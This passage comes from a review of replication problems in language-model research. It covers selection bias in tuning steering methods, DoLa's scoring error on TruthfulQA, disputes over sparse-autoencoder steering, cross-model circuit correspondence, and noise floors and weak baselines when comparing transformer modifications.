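The default results already include some retuning. For each model and task, Da Silva and colleagues took the best result over all layers and both default head counts. On a 32-layer model, that is the best of 64 settings, compared with 2,048 in the full search. Keeping the original layer as well could not have produced more successes than the default row shows, and would probably have produced fewer. The three-fifths figure therefore probably understates the share of reported successes that needed some retuning.

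Selection bias affects both rows because the recovery formula uses the highest score over all settings on the 50 test items, and the paper describes no separate validation set. At a true accuracy of 50%, the best-of-k bound is about 28 points for the full search and still about 20 points for 64 settings.

The bias should be much smaller when a vector does almost nothing. At a true accuracy of 2%, one score on 50 items has a standard error of 2 points, so chance won't make such a vector look like a success. The bias should be larger for pairs just below a threshold. Suppose a model gets 80% right with five examples, and a vector must recover 90% of that, or 72%, to pass. A setting with a true accuracy of 66% passes if its score is 6 points too high, which is less than one standard error, and a search over several equally good settings will probably find one that passes.

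Da Silva and colleagues used only 50 items to save computing time, arguing that only large differences matter for their conclusions. This is reasonable for their main conclusion, that the methods often fail, because choosing the best setting on the test items makes failures look rarer. It is less satisfactory for working out how much of the gain from retuning is selection bias and how much is real fitting, which would require scoring the chosen settings on new word pairs.

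Some of the gain from retuning almost certainly comes from fitting the settings to the model. On the task of naming capitals, GPT-J came close to its best accuracy with a vector built from 2 of its 448 heads. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector had no effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, so neither 2 nor 16 heads could have worked. Accuracy then kept rising up to 512 heads, and chance is a poor explanation for such a steady rise.

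The best settings also depended on the task. Translation from English worked best with 64 or 128 heads, while most other tasks needed fewer. On the smaller models, the search took about an hour and a half of computing for each model and task, plus 40 minutes to build the vector.

Retuning did not rescue everything. After the full search, 24% of pairs still failed to recover half the performance. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures, including their depth, number of heads and type of attention, and found no consistent pattern that explained the failures. Additional training for chat didn't have a consistent effect either: on average it helped function vectors and hurt task vectors. Task vectors worked fairly well on all seven of the larger models tested. (The task-vector results leave out Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 because of changes between versions of Hugging Face's software.)

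### DoLa and the missing softmax

DoLa, the third method, tries to make a model's answers more factual. Chuang and colleagues, who published it in 2024, assumed that factual knowledge enters a prediction gradually, mostly in the later layers. A token whose probability rises late should therefore be a better answer than one that was already likely early on. For each new token, DoLa works as follows:

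1. Use the logit lens to get predictions from a set of earlier layers, and choose the layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones.
2. Discard tokens whose probability is below a fraction α of the most likely token's.
3. Score each remaining token by log(final probability / earlier probability).
4. Apply a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose an earlier layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 30% and "Canberra" 5% as the capital of Australia, and the final layer gives them 45% and 40%. The probability of "Sydney" has grown by a factor of 1.5 and that of "Canberra" by a factor of 8, so DoLa chooses "Canberra". If these are the only tokens left, the softmax gives "Canberra" 84%.

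Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax when they scored answers on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. These are normally log probabilities, which are never positive, so extra tokens can't raise the total. DoLa's raw scores were all positive, so every extra token raised it. This favoured long answers, and in several questions the longest answer was the right one.

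TruthfulQA's MC2 score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers. Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised it from 0.41 to 0.64 on the original Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues restored the softmax and got 0.52, so about half of the gain disappeared. They then ran the model without DoLa, made all the final logits positive, added 20 to each and skipped the softmax. The table shows the MC2 scores from their own runs.

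| Model | No steering | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Length bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Anyone who applied DoLa with its original scoring to Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo would have seen large gains and could have reported that the method generalizes. Testing on more questions of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake, because the scoring would have favoured long answers on those too.

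Even on Llama 1, some of the corrected gain depends on the settings. With steering and α = 0.1, the value Chuang and colleagues used, the model picked the single true answer 25% of the time, compared with 26% without steering. It reached 32% only when Da Silva and colleagues set α to 0.

On FACTOR, a test in which the model must recognise the correct continuation of a news text, DoLa raised Llama 1's accuracy from 58% to 63% and lowered Pythia's from 51% to 48%. The other eight models' accuracy changed by no more than about one point. Da Silva and colleagues chose the best of nine settings for each model using the test questions themselves. Since this favours DoLa, the lack of gains in most models is good evidence against it, at least for the layer ranges they tried. The large fall for Qwen 2 72B in the table is weaker evidence, because they chose that model's settings by a different measure.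 With α = 0.1, the model's MC2 score was 0.60.

They suggest that the assumption behind DoLa is wrong for most models. When they tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers, both generally began to rise at the same late layer, so comparing the final layer with an earlier one did little to separate them.

### Sparse autoencoders and AxBench

A dispute about sparse autoencoders also stems from differences in tuning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label each one with a concept, such as baseball, usually by having a language model describe the texts that activate it. Adding a feature to the residual stream can steer a model towards that concept.

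Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with other ways of making a model bring up a concept. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models. A language model judged each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

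overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

For each concept and steering method, Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions and scored the best one on five other instructions. This keeps selection bias out of the score, but the result still depends on fitting a strength to each concept. Prompting has no strength to tune, but another language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept. Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165.

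In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that the benchmark had used the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the text the model reads, while others make the model write about it, and few do both. To find the second kind, they amplified each feature while the model read "In my experience," and checked whether words linked to the feature became more likely. They dropped the features that scored low. The table compares their results on Gemma-2-9B with the original ones.

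| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned from labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun without filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
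| Sparse autoencoder, rerun with strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Rerunning the method without any filtering produced three quarters of the increase from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31, and nearly three tenths of the increase at layer 20. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, or that the judge's scores are unstable. They did not rerun the other methods, whose scores might also have risen.

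The filter also changes which concepts are scored. Suppose a method scores 0 on two concepts and 0.6 on two others, for an average of 0.3. Dropping the first two raises the average to 0.6 without improving the steering of any concept. In a separate sample of features, even a cut-off ten times as lenient as the strictest removed about 60%. The filtered score is useful to someone who can choose among concepts, but the other methods' scores still cover the full list, including concepts for which the sparse autoencoder had no suitable feature.

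Wu, Arora and colleagues had already acknowledged that poor labels partly explained the low scores. They had also tried using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, but the average score was slightly lower, at 0.157. Arad and colleagues' distinction plausibly explains the drop, since a feature that detects a concept well may do little to produce it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not always the best for steering it.

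A second reply, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), changed the labels by matching features in Gemma-2-9B to the topic tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. It kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, the sparse autoencoder came close to LoRA's score from AxBench but remained below prompting.

They tuned their procedure on layer 32 and seven forums, and held out layer 17 and four other forums for testing. For each feature, they chose one of 20 strengths by cross-validation, so they did not score a strength on the same responses they used to choose it.

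The comparison with LoRA is less even, because Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results on the new labels with LoRA's old score on the old labels. Prompting also did better with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen also explain part of their method by saying that AxBench used one strength for all features. According to *AxBench*, its researchers chose the strength separately for every concept, so a shared strength cannot explain the improvement.

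All three papers rank prompting above sparse autoencoders. It is still unclear how sparse autoencoders rank against other ways of changing a model's internals, because neither reply compared the methods in fresh runs on the same concepts and labels. All the results come from Gemma 2 models, so they don't show that any choice of features carries over to another model family.

### Side effects and reliability

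A method can score well on steering while damaging a model's other abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two sizes of Gemma 2, measuring knowledge, mathematics, safety, social bias and other outcomes as well as the intended effect. On both models, any activation steering method that made the model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did also caused larger side effects overall. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods on Gemma-2-9B, raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2 but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale.

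Yang and colleagues plot these results over a range of strengths for each adjustable method, so the comparison does not depend on one favourable strength. For tests in other languages, they fixed one strength per method, chosen on the full set of English evaluation prompts. They acknowledge that this may be somewhat optimistic, but a single choice over as many as 500 concepts leaves little room for selection bias. With Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, the intended effect often persisted, but fluency and relevance fell further.

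The choice of layer may matter more. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which three of those methods already used. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B and about halfway through Gemma-2-9B. In AxBench, steering with the difference between average activations scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20. Using the same layer for every method can put a method at a disadvantage if it works better at another layer.

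Steering can also work on average but fail on individual prompts. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, using one Llama 2 chat model and a fixed layer. The average effect was positive, but steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions (from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour).

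They also built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but none of the seven kinds clearly worked better than the others. For this model, the choice of behaviour mattered far more than the prompt format.

Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between matching and non-matching answers pointed in similar directions. Braun's (2025) thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, proposes using this similarity as a practical diagnostic. A researcher could calculate it from the training examples on a new model before seeing any steering results, which would leave less room for trying settings until one works.

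Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, looked for a similar shortcut for steering with sparse autoencoders, which normally requires a separate strength for each feature. They found that the position of a feature's direction relative to its neighbours in the dictionary partly predicts how much strength it needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, the same measurements predicted whether a feature would respond to steering, but not how much strength the responsive features needed, so a researcher would still have to tune those features individually.

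## Whether the same mechanism is found again in another model

Researchers judge a steering method by how it changes a model's behaviour. Those who study circuits often go further and claim to have found the same mechanism in a second model. No two models have the same weights, so the researcher has to decide which similarities to require, and that decision can determine whether the two mechanisms count as the same.

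### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott borrows an approach from neuroscience, where researchers compare types of cell across brains even though no two brains are identical. He proposes five ways in which components of different models can correspond. The table illustrates them with previous-token heads, attention heads that attend mainly to the token just before the current one.

| Correspondence | What has to match | Example claim |
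|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Every model has heads that attend to the previous token. |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in every model. |
| Positional | Its layer, by number or by proportion of depth | They sit halfway through the layers in every model. |
| Relational | How it connects to other components | Induction heads in a later layer use their output in every model. |
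| Configurational | Where its weights lie among all possible weights | Their weights fall in the same region in every model. |

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Harry Potter", the head predicts "Potter" after a second "Harry". Trott argues that induction heads match across models in four of the five ways. In a later essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025), he adds that he knows of no study that has tested the configurational match.

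### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested two of these criteria, timing and position, on nine versions of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The nine versions differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. He ran each model at 16 points in its training on sentences from ten English stories and gave every head a score:

score = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1)

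Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the share of token i's attention that goes to the token before it, and the sum starts at the second token. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

In all four model sizes, the highest score began to climb around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed faster and reached a higher peak.

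The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, the heads tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, they showed only some tendency to appear in the middle layers. The positional results also changed when Trott divided each head's previous-token attention by its attention to the current token, while the timing results stayed the same.

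Researchers could use these data to report either that previous-token heads generalize, because they appear at the expected time in every model, or that they don't, because they may be in a different layer from one seed to the next.

The evidence on timing is good for Pythia, but the correlations overstate it. Twelve of the 16 training points fall within the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, so any two curves that stay low until then and end high will correlate strongly. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in scale, so a model whose scores were half as large as another's throughout would still correlate perfectly with it. All the models trained on the same text, which may be why the heads appear at the same time.

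Trott measured where the heads attend, but he did not ablate them to see what they contribute. He calls this a purely behavioural test in his essay, where his example of a functional match is two circuits whose removal changes behaviour in similar ways. So "functional" can mean a matching attention pattern or a matching effect. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports one head with extreme previous-token attention in each of three small models. These heads match in attention pattern, though they are in different layers (6, 3 and 5).

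### The same type of head with a different effect

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that mechanisms persist even when individual heads change. They used EAP-IG to follow the circuits for four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and task performance stayed stable.

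To test whether the algorithm for IOI also stayed the same, the researchers worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M and divided it into three steps. For each step, they calculated the share of the total effect that came from attention heads of the expected types. If all heads together changed the logit difference by 4 and the expected types accounted for 3 of that, the share would be 75%. In every model with 160 million parameters or more, the last step scored above 70% and the others generally scored above 50%.

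These scores depend on how easily a head qualifies. A name mover head had to pass a copying test on more than 10% of examples, while an induction or duplicate token head needed only an above-average score and a manual check. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but they used the same ones throughout training. This is a fair defence of the claim that little changed over time, but a weaker defence of the claim that different models share an algorithm, because a lenient threshold makes agreement easier to find in all of them.

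They also counted induction and duplicate token heads together in one step. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate token heads, while larger models' circuits do, and a combined score can hide that difference. Copy suppression heads lower the score of words that have already appeared. They do this in both GPT-2 small and Pythia, but in GPT-2 small they hurt performance on IOI by suppressing the right name, while in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one.

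Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this distinction directly on three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Xu used fixed rules to select heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. For IOI, the changes in percentage points were:

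| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu found heads with the name-mover and S-inhibition patterns in all three models, but a different type of head mattered most in each. Xu concludes that the procedure, but not the circuit, transfers between models.

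The choice of metric affects this conclusion too. Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. A researcher who counted a drop in either measure as evidence could report that S-inhibition heads contribute to IOI in all three models, while one who looked for the largest drop in accuracy would report three different circuits.

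A strict criterion can also rule out a reasonable match. Xu tested three more tasks and writes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same main type of head at a comparable effect size. But in one task, the model is told which cities two people live in and must then say where one of them lives. Previous-token heads mattered most for this task in both OLMo and OLMoE, and ablating them lowered performance by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE, which many readers would call comparable.

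In Xu's study, ablating the name movers in Pythia 1B slightly improved accuracy. This seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, but the two studies may have selected different heads under the same name. Tigges and colleagues defined name movers by what they copy and measured their direct effect on the output. Xu defined them by where they attend and measured accuracy after ablating five at once.

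### Comparing activations instead of heads

Researchers can avoid naming types of head by comparing the models' activations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models solve a task in the same way without describing what that way is. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Each round has two such checks. If s is the number of checks in which the model's own variant is closer, and n is the number of rounds, then

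score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the checks split evenly, the test can't distinguish the models and the score is 1. If a model's own variant is closer in 19 of 20 checks, the score is 1 − |19/10 − 1|, or 0.1.

On IOI, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. Sun and Toneva infer that anyone who has interpreted Pythia-160M has also interpreted Pythia-2.8B for this task. That is true only if the description ignores the missing duplicate token heads. The level of description also matters in their calibration, for which they built models that check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods based on sorting had an average score of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with two methods based on counting, so whether the four sorting methods are "the same" depends on where one sets the cut-off.

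The unit of comparison can matter even more than the cut-off. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba, a language model of similar size that does not use attention. They trained sparse autoencoders on both and paired each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, nearly as high as the 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds. When they paired individual neurons instead, they found almost no similarity.

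Each Pythia feature had nearly 590,000 Mamba features to match with, so selection bias may explain some of the 0.74, but probably little, because the neurons were also paired with their best match and still showed almost no similarity. A larger concern is that the closest pairs were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, such as punctuation marks or word endings, and the two models share a tokenizer and training data. Matched features did tend to sit at similar relative depths. For example, features from layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had their partners around layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

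*What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that features from two separately trained autoencoders have no built-in correspondence. The researcher has to choose a rule for matching them, and "highest correlation" is only one option.

Usama and Chang compared 91 pairs of models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and found that early layers were similar but late layers were dissimilar. Similarity fell by more than 0.40 from early to late layers in 89 of the pairs. They conclude that findings about how models process their input should carry over between architectures, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't.

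The evidence for this boundary is mixed. Usama and Chang also report a similarity of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with their average of 0.274 for the late ones. Nor does high similarity show that the models reach correct answers in the same way. Similarity was higher on questions that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. Xu's results are another reason for caution, because the previous-token heads that Pythia 1B needs for IOI are in layers 1 to 7 of its 16, yet ablating such heads in OLMo did no harm.

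### The same procedure with different neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used the same procedure across model families but chose new neurons each time. The test used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Qwen3-1.7B then answered "Simba".

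Yavuz wrote down the rules before the first run of this experiment and applied them unchanged to Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The replacement made the models prefer the intermediate answer on 10 of 11 questions for Qwen, 10 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma, while replacing twelve random neurons never did. This is strong evidence that the procedure works on three small models from different families.

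The neurons were specific to each question, even within one model. On its own question, a typical group of neurons shifted the logit difference by 1.5 to 1.9 times the amount needed to erase the model's preference for the right answer. On other questions, the same neurons shifted it by only 9% to 18% of that amount. They still worked when Yavuz reworded the original question.

More than one set of neurons in a model may be able to change an answer, so there may be no single set to look for in another model. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, looking for two that shared no neurons and could each change the answer. Among the questions where the full group worked, such pairs existed for 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. This difference between families may be due more to the models' confidence in their original answers than to their mechanisms. Such pairs existed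 for 13 of the 15 questions where the original logit difference was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher, though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

### When a functional match is enough

One defence of a ported method is that only function matters. A researcher who wants to switch off a behaviour needs a component that controls it, and has little reason to care which layer that component is in. Trott thinks a functional match is probably the only kind that is strictly necessary, and that other kinds of match add confidence. Requiring identical connections would be too strict, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that repeated extractions from a single model produce different circuits.

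The defence works if the researcher defined the function before looking and the new model could have failed the test. Yavuz's two-step questions meet both conditions. The neurons could have left the answer unchanged, and in a few cases they did. Trott's measure could also have given a negative result. Every model has a highest-scoring head, but early in training even that head pays little attention to the previous token.

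Finding a mechanism again in another model does not show that it generalizes if the researcher loosened the definition until something qualified. In a pilot experiment on capital cities, Yavuz first required a subset of neurons to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right answer. None of the 4,096 subsets did. Yavuz then required only half of the full group's effect. Because the full group removed about 27% of the preference, this lowered the threshold from 50% to roughly 14%. It also guaranteed that every group would have at least one qualifying subset, since the full group counts as a subset of itself. Yavuz reports both the change and the original failure, but a paper that gave only the second threshold would have made the result look like a success.

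A definition can also be too loose from the start. The 12 neurons in the pilot passed several common checks. Setting them to zero hurt performance, zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. But replacing their values with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Li and Subramani found an extreme case in Gemma 2 models, where one method returned identical circuits of heads and MLPs for IOI and for Boolean logic, so we learn little about IOI from finding "the IOI circuit" in such a model.

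Xu's task about where people live shows how a fix for one model can be mistaken for a general rule. In Pythia 1B, ablating the five selected heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, so the heads were interfering with the task. Xu noticed that four of them attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, excluded all heads of that kind and replaced the four with others. Ablating the new set lowered accuracy by 16 points, as one would expect of a real circuit. New prompts would probably have confirmed this result. But in OLMo, the same exclusion removed the heads the task depended on. Ablating the original five there had lowered accuracy by 27 points, while ablating their replacements lowered it by less than one.

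## Replications in machine learning: shared training recipes and corrected baselines

Researchers who change how language models are built or trained also claim that their improvements carry over to other models. Some replications test these claims by training every method with the same recipe, so that nobody can adjust the settings to suit one of them. Others rerun the baseline, in case the original comparison used a weak one.

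### One recipe for every method

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer since 2017, but few are widely used. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 of them, one at a time, in the same 223-million-parameter model. They kept the data and nearly all the training settings fixed, and held either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly constant. They compared each variant with the unmodified model on predicting held-out text, on three language tasks after further training, and on English-to-German translation.

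Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Of those that helped, some were small, such as a different activation function (the formula applied to each hidden unit of the MLP), some made the model larger or slower, and some came from researchers who had worked in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. Those last methods may have had an advantage, because their inventors could have fitted the details to that code before the comparison began.

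The results also depended on the task. A change called transparent attention raised the translation score from 26.62 to 26.80 but lowered the average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 71.66 to 54.31. A researcher who tested it only on translation could have reported a small gain.

For the three language tasks, Narang and colleagues saved each model at regular intervals and reported the version that scored best on the validation data. On SuperGLUE they chose from about 100 versions, which inflates the scores. But they chose from the same number for every variant, so comparisons between variants should be less distorted than the scores.

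Coding mistakes could also have made good ideas look useless, so the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions. The six who replied all confirmed they were correct. The researchers departed from the shared recipe only for Rezero and Fixup, which did much worse than the baseline with the standard optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's weights. They gave these two a different optimizer, but both still predicted text worse than the baseline.

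### The noise floor and the correction for many tests

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. Their list of 20 methods consists of a baseline and the 19 modifications they tested. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens with the same optimizer and learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

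To find the noise floor, the spread of results from rerunning the same setup with different random seeds, they trained the baseline three times. It scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, which gives a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.208 points. They then expressed every other score as a distance from the baseline:

z = (score − 48.29) / 0.208

A modification with a z between −2 and 2, which means a difference of less than about 0.4 points, counted as indistinguishable from the baseline. Seven of the 19 modifications fell in this range, six did better and six did worse. (Zhao and colleagues give eight instead of seven because they include the baseline.)

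One of the seven, Softmax-Cap, limits very large attention scores. Such scores hardly ever occurred in these models, so Softmax-Cap was almost a fourth run of the baseline. It still scored 0.25 points above the average of the three baseline runs.

Testing 19 modifications creates the selection problem described earlier. If none of them had an effect, and each independent test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the modification does nothing. To account for the number of tests, the Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by that number. This raises the p-value for the modification HybridNorm from about 0.0014 to 0.027, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the p-value for QK-Norm from about 0.012 to 0.23, which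 is above it.

| Modification | Score | z | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 49.22% | 4.47 | 0.00015 |
| HybridNorm | 48.96% | 3.19 | 0.027 |
| QK-Norm | 48.82% | 2.51 | 0.23 |
| Sandwich Norm | 48.80% | 2.45 | 0.27 |
| ReLU² | 48.78% | 2.36 | 0.35 |
| Selective Attention | 48.74% | 2.15 | 0.61 |

After the correction, the only remaining gains were from Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which changes where the model normalizes its activations. Five of the six losses also remained.

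The evidence for HybridNorm is weaker than its corrected p-value suggests, because the calculation treats 0.208 as the exact noise level when it is an estimate from only three runs. A t-test that allowed for this would give a p-value of about 0.1 even before correction. The evidence for Softpick is better because Zhao and colleagues trained it twice more. The new runs scored 49.05% and 49.31%, both above all three baseline runs, so Softpick's first score was not just due to a lucky seed.

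The noise floor may also not cover all the randomness in training. According to the paper's main text, the seeds changed both the starting weights and the order of the training data, but according to an appendix, the order was fixed. If it was fixed, the true noise floor may be higher.

### From 1.2 billion to 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then tried 12 of the modifications in a model with 3 billion parameters. With HybridNorm, the calculations broke down in three runs with different seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Training also broke down with two other modifications, which had already done worse than the baseline at the smaller size. Of the two gains that had survived the correction, only Softpick's was left.

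The larger models also give some reason to think that the modifications inside the noise floor could be useful. Seven promising modifications finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all of them beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of the seven had been indistinguishable from the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters but ranked first and third at 3 billion. Softpick ranked sixth. A single run at the smaller size may have been too noisy to detect a small benefit.

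But all seven gains depend on one baseline run, so an unlucky seed there would have raised all of them. The smallest gain is more than four times the noise floor at 1.2 billion parameters. If the noise is similar at 3 billion, an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the gains entirely, but it could explain part of them. Zhao and colleagues rely only on the direction of the effects, not on their ranking.

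The evidence that some modifications do harm is much stronger. Sigmoid Attention, which changes how attention weights are calculated, lowered scores by 16 points at the smaller size and 18 at the larger. At 1.2 billion parameters, its prediction error on held-out text was only 2.4% above the baseline's, so a researcher who measured only that error might have thought the change nearly harmless.

### What a shared recipe can measure

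One objection to a shared recipe is that a new method may need its own settings. Suppose the baseline scores 50% at its best learning rate, while a new method scores 48% at that rate and 53% at a lower one. The new method would be 2 points behind if both used the baseline's rate, but 3 points ahead if each used its own best rate. Both results would be correct. The shared recipe measures how well a method does without adaptation, which is useful to someone who wants to use it without searching for better settings, but it can't show the best the method can do.

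HybridNorm may be such a case. Zhao and colleagues kept the same learning rate when they moved to the larger model, and they accept that HybridNorm might have trained under a different recipe. They claim only that it fails under the shared one.

Narang and colleagues answered the objection by arguing that a truly useful modification should not depend heavily on the settings. They also thought that if the settings were to blame, at least a few modifications would have happened to suit them, yet very few did better than the baseline. The first argument is reasonable for people choosing which model to build, though it doesn't show that an idea fails when properly tuned. The second is weaker because the settings came from T5, an existing model very similar to the baseline, and so were more likely to suit the baseline than any of the modifications.

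They also tried tuning one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. With the shared recipe, its prediction loss was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline (lower is better). Only two of the 25 configurations they tried improved on that result, and the better one reached 2.265, closing about three fifths of the gap. Some of that improvement may be selection bias, since the model's loss varied between reruns with a standard deviation of 0.036. The successful settings also cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removes much of what made the method distinctive. Because they tuned only one method, the test can't show how the other 40 or so would have responded to tuning.

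A shared recipe may require researchers to change the method. The original HyperConnections method mixes information both entering and leaving each component. The code Zhao and colleagues used did not give access to the input, so they built a simpler version that works only on the output. It lost 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion, but these results are little evidence about the original method. They also simplified Selective Attention, which still did slightly better than the baseline.

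One compromise is to allow every method the same amount of tuning, as AxBench did for steering strengths, but the results then include any gains from that tuning.

### Seven papers and a disputed starting score

A method can also look better than it is because the baseline did badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) looked for this problem in seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for mathematics and reasoning. In this kind of training, a language model answers questions, a program rewards each answer (normally 1 if correct and 0 if wrong), and rewarded answers become more likely. Several of the papers reported large gains with rewards that contained little or no information about the right answer.

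Chandak and colleagues compared the papers' scores for the models before training with official figures from Qwen's developers or standardized evaluations by other researchers. By this comparison, the starting scores in most of the papers were much too low. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the official or standardized figure for the untrained one. Chandak and colleagues suspected that training had partly taught the models to answer in the expected format, which a better prompt could have achieved without training.

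The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Some of the official figures came from prompts with worked examples, while some of the trained models had to answer without any. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt.

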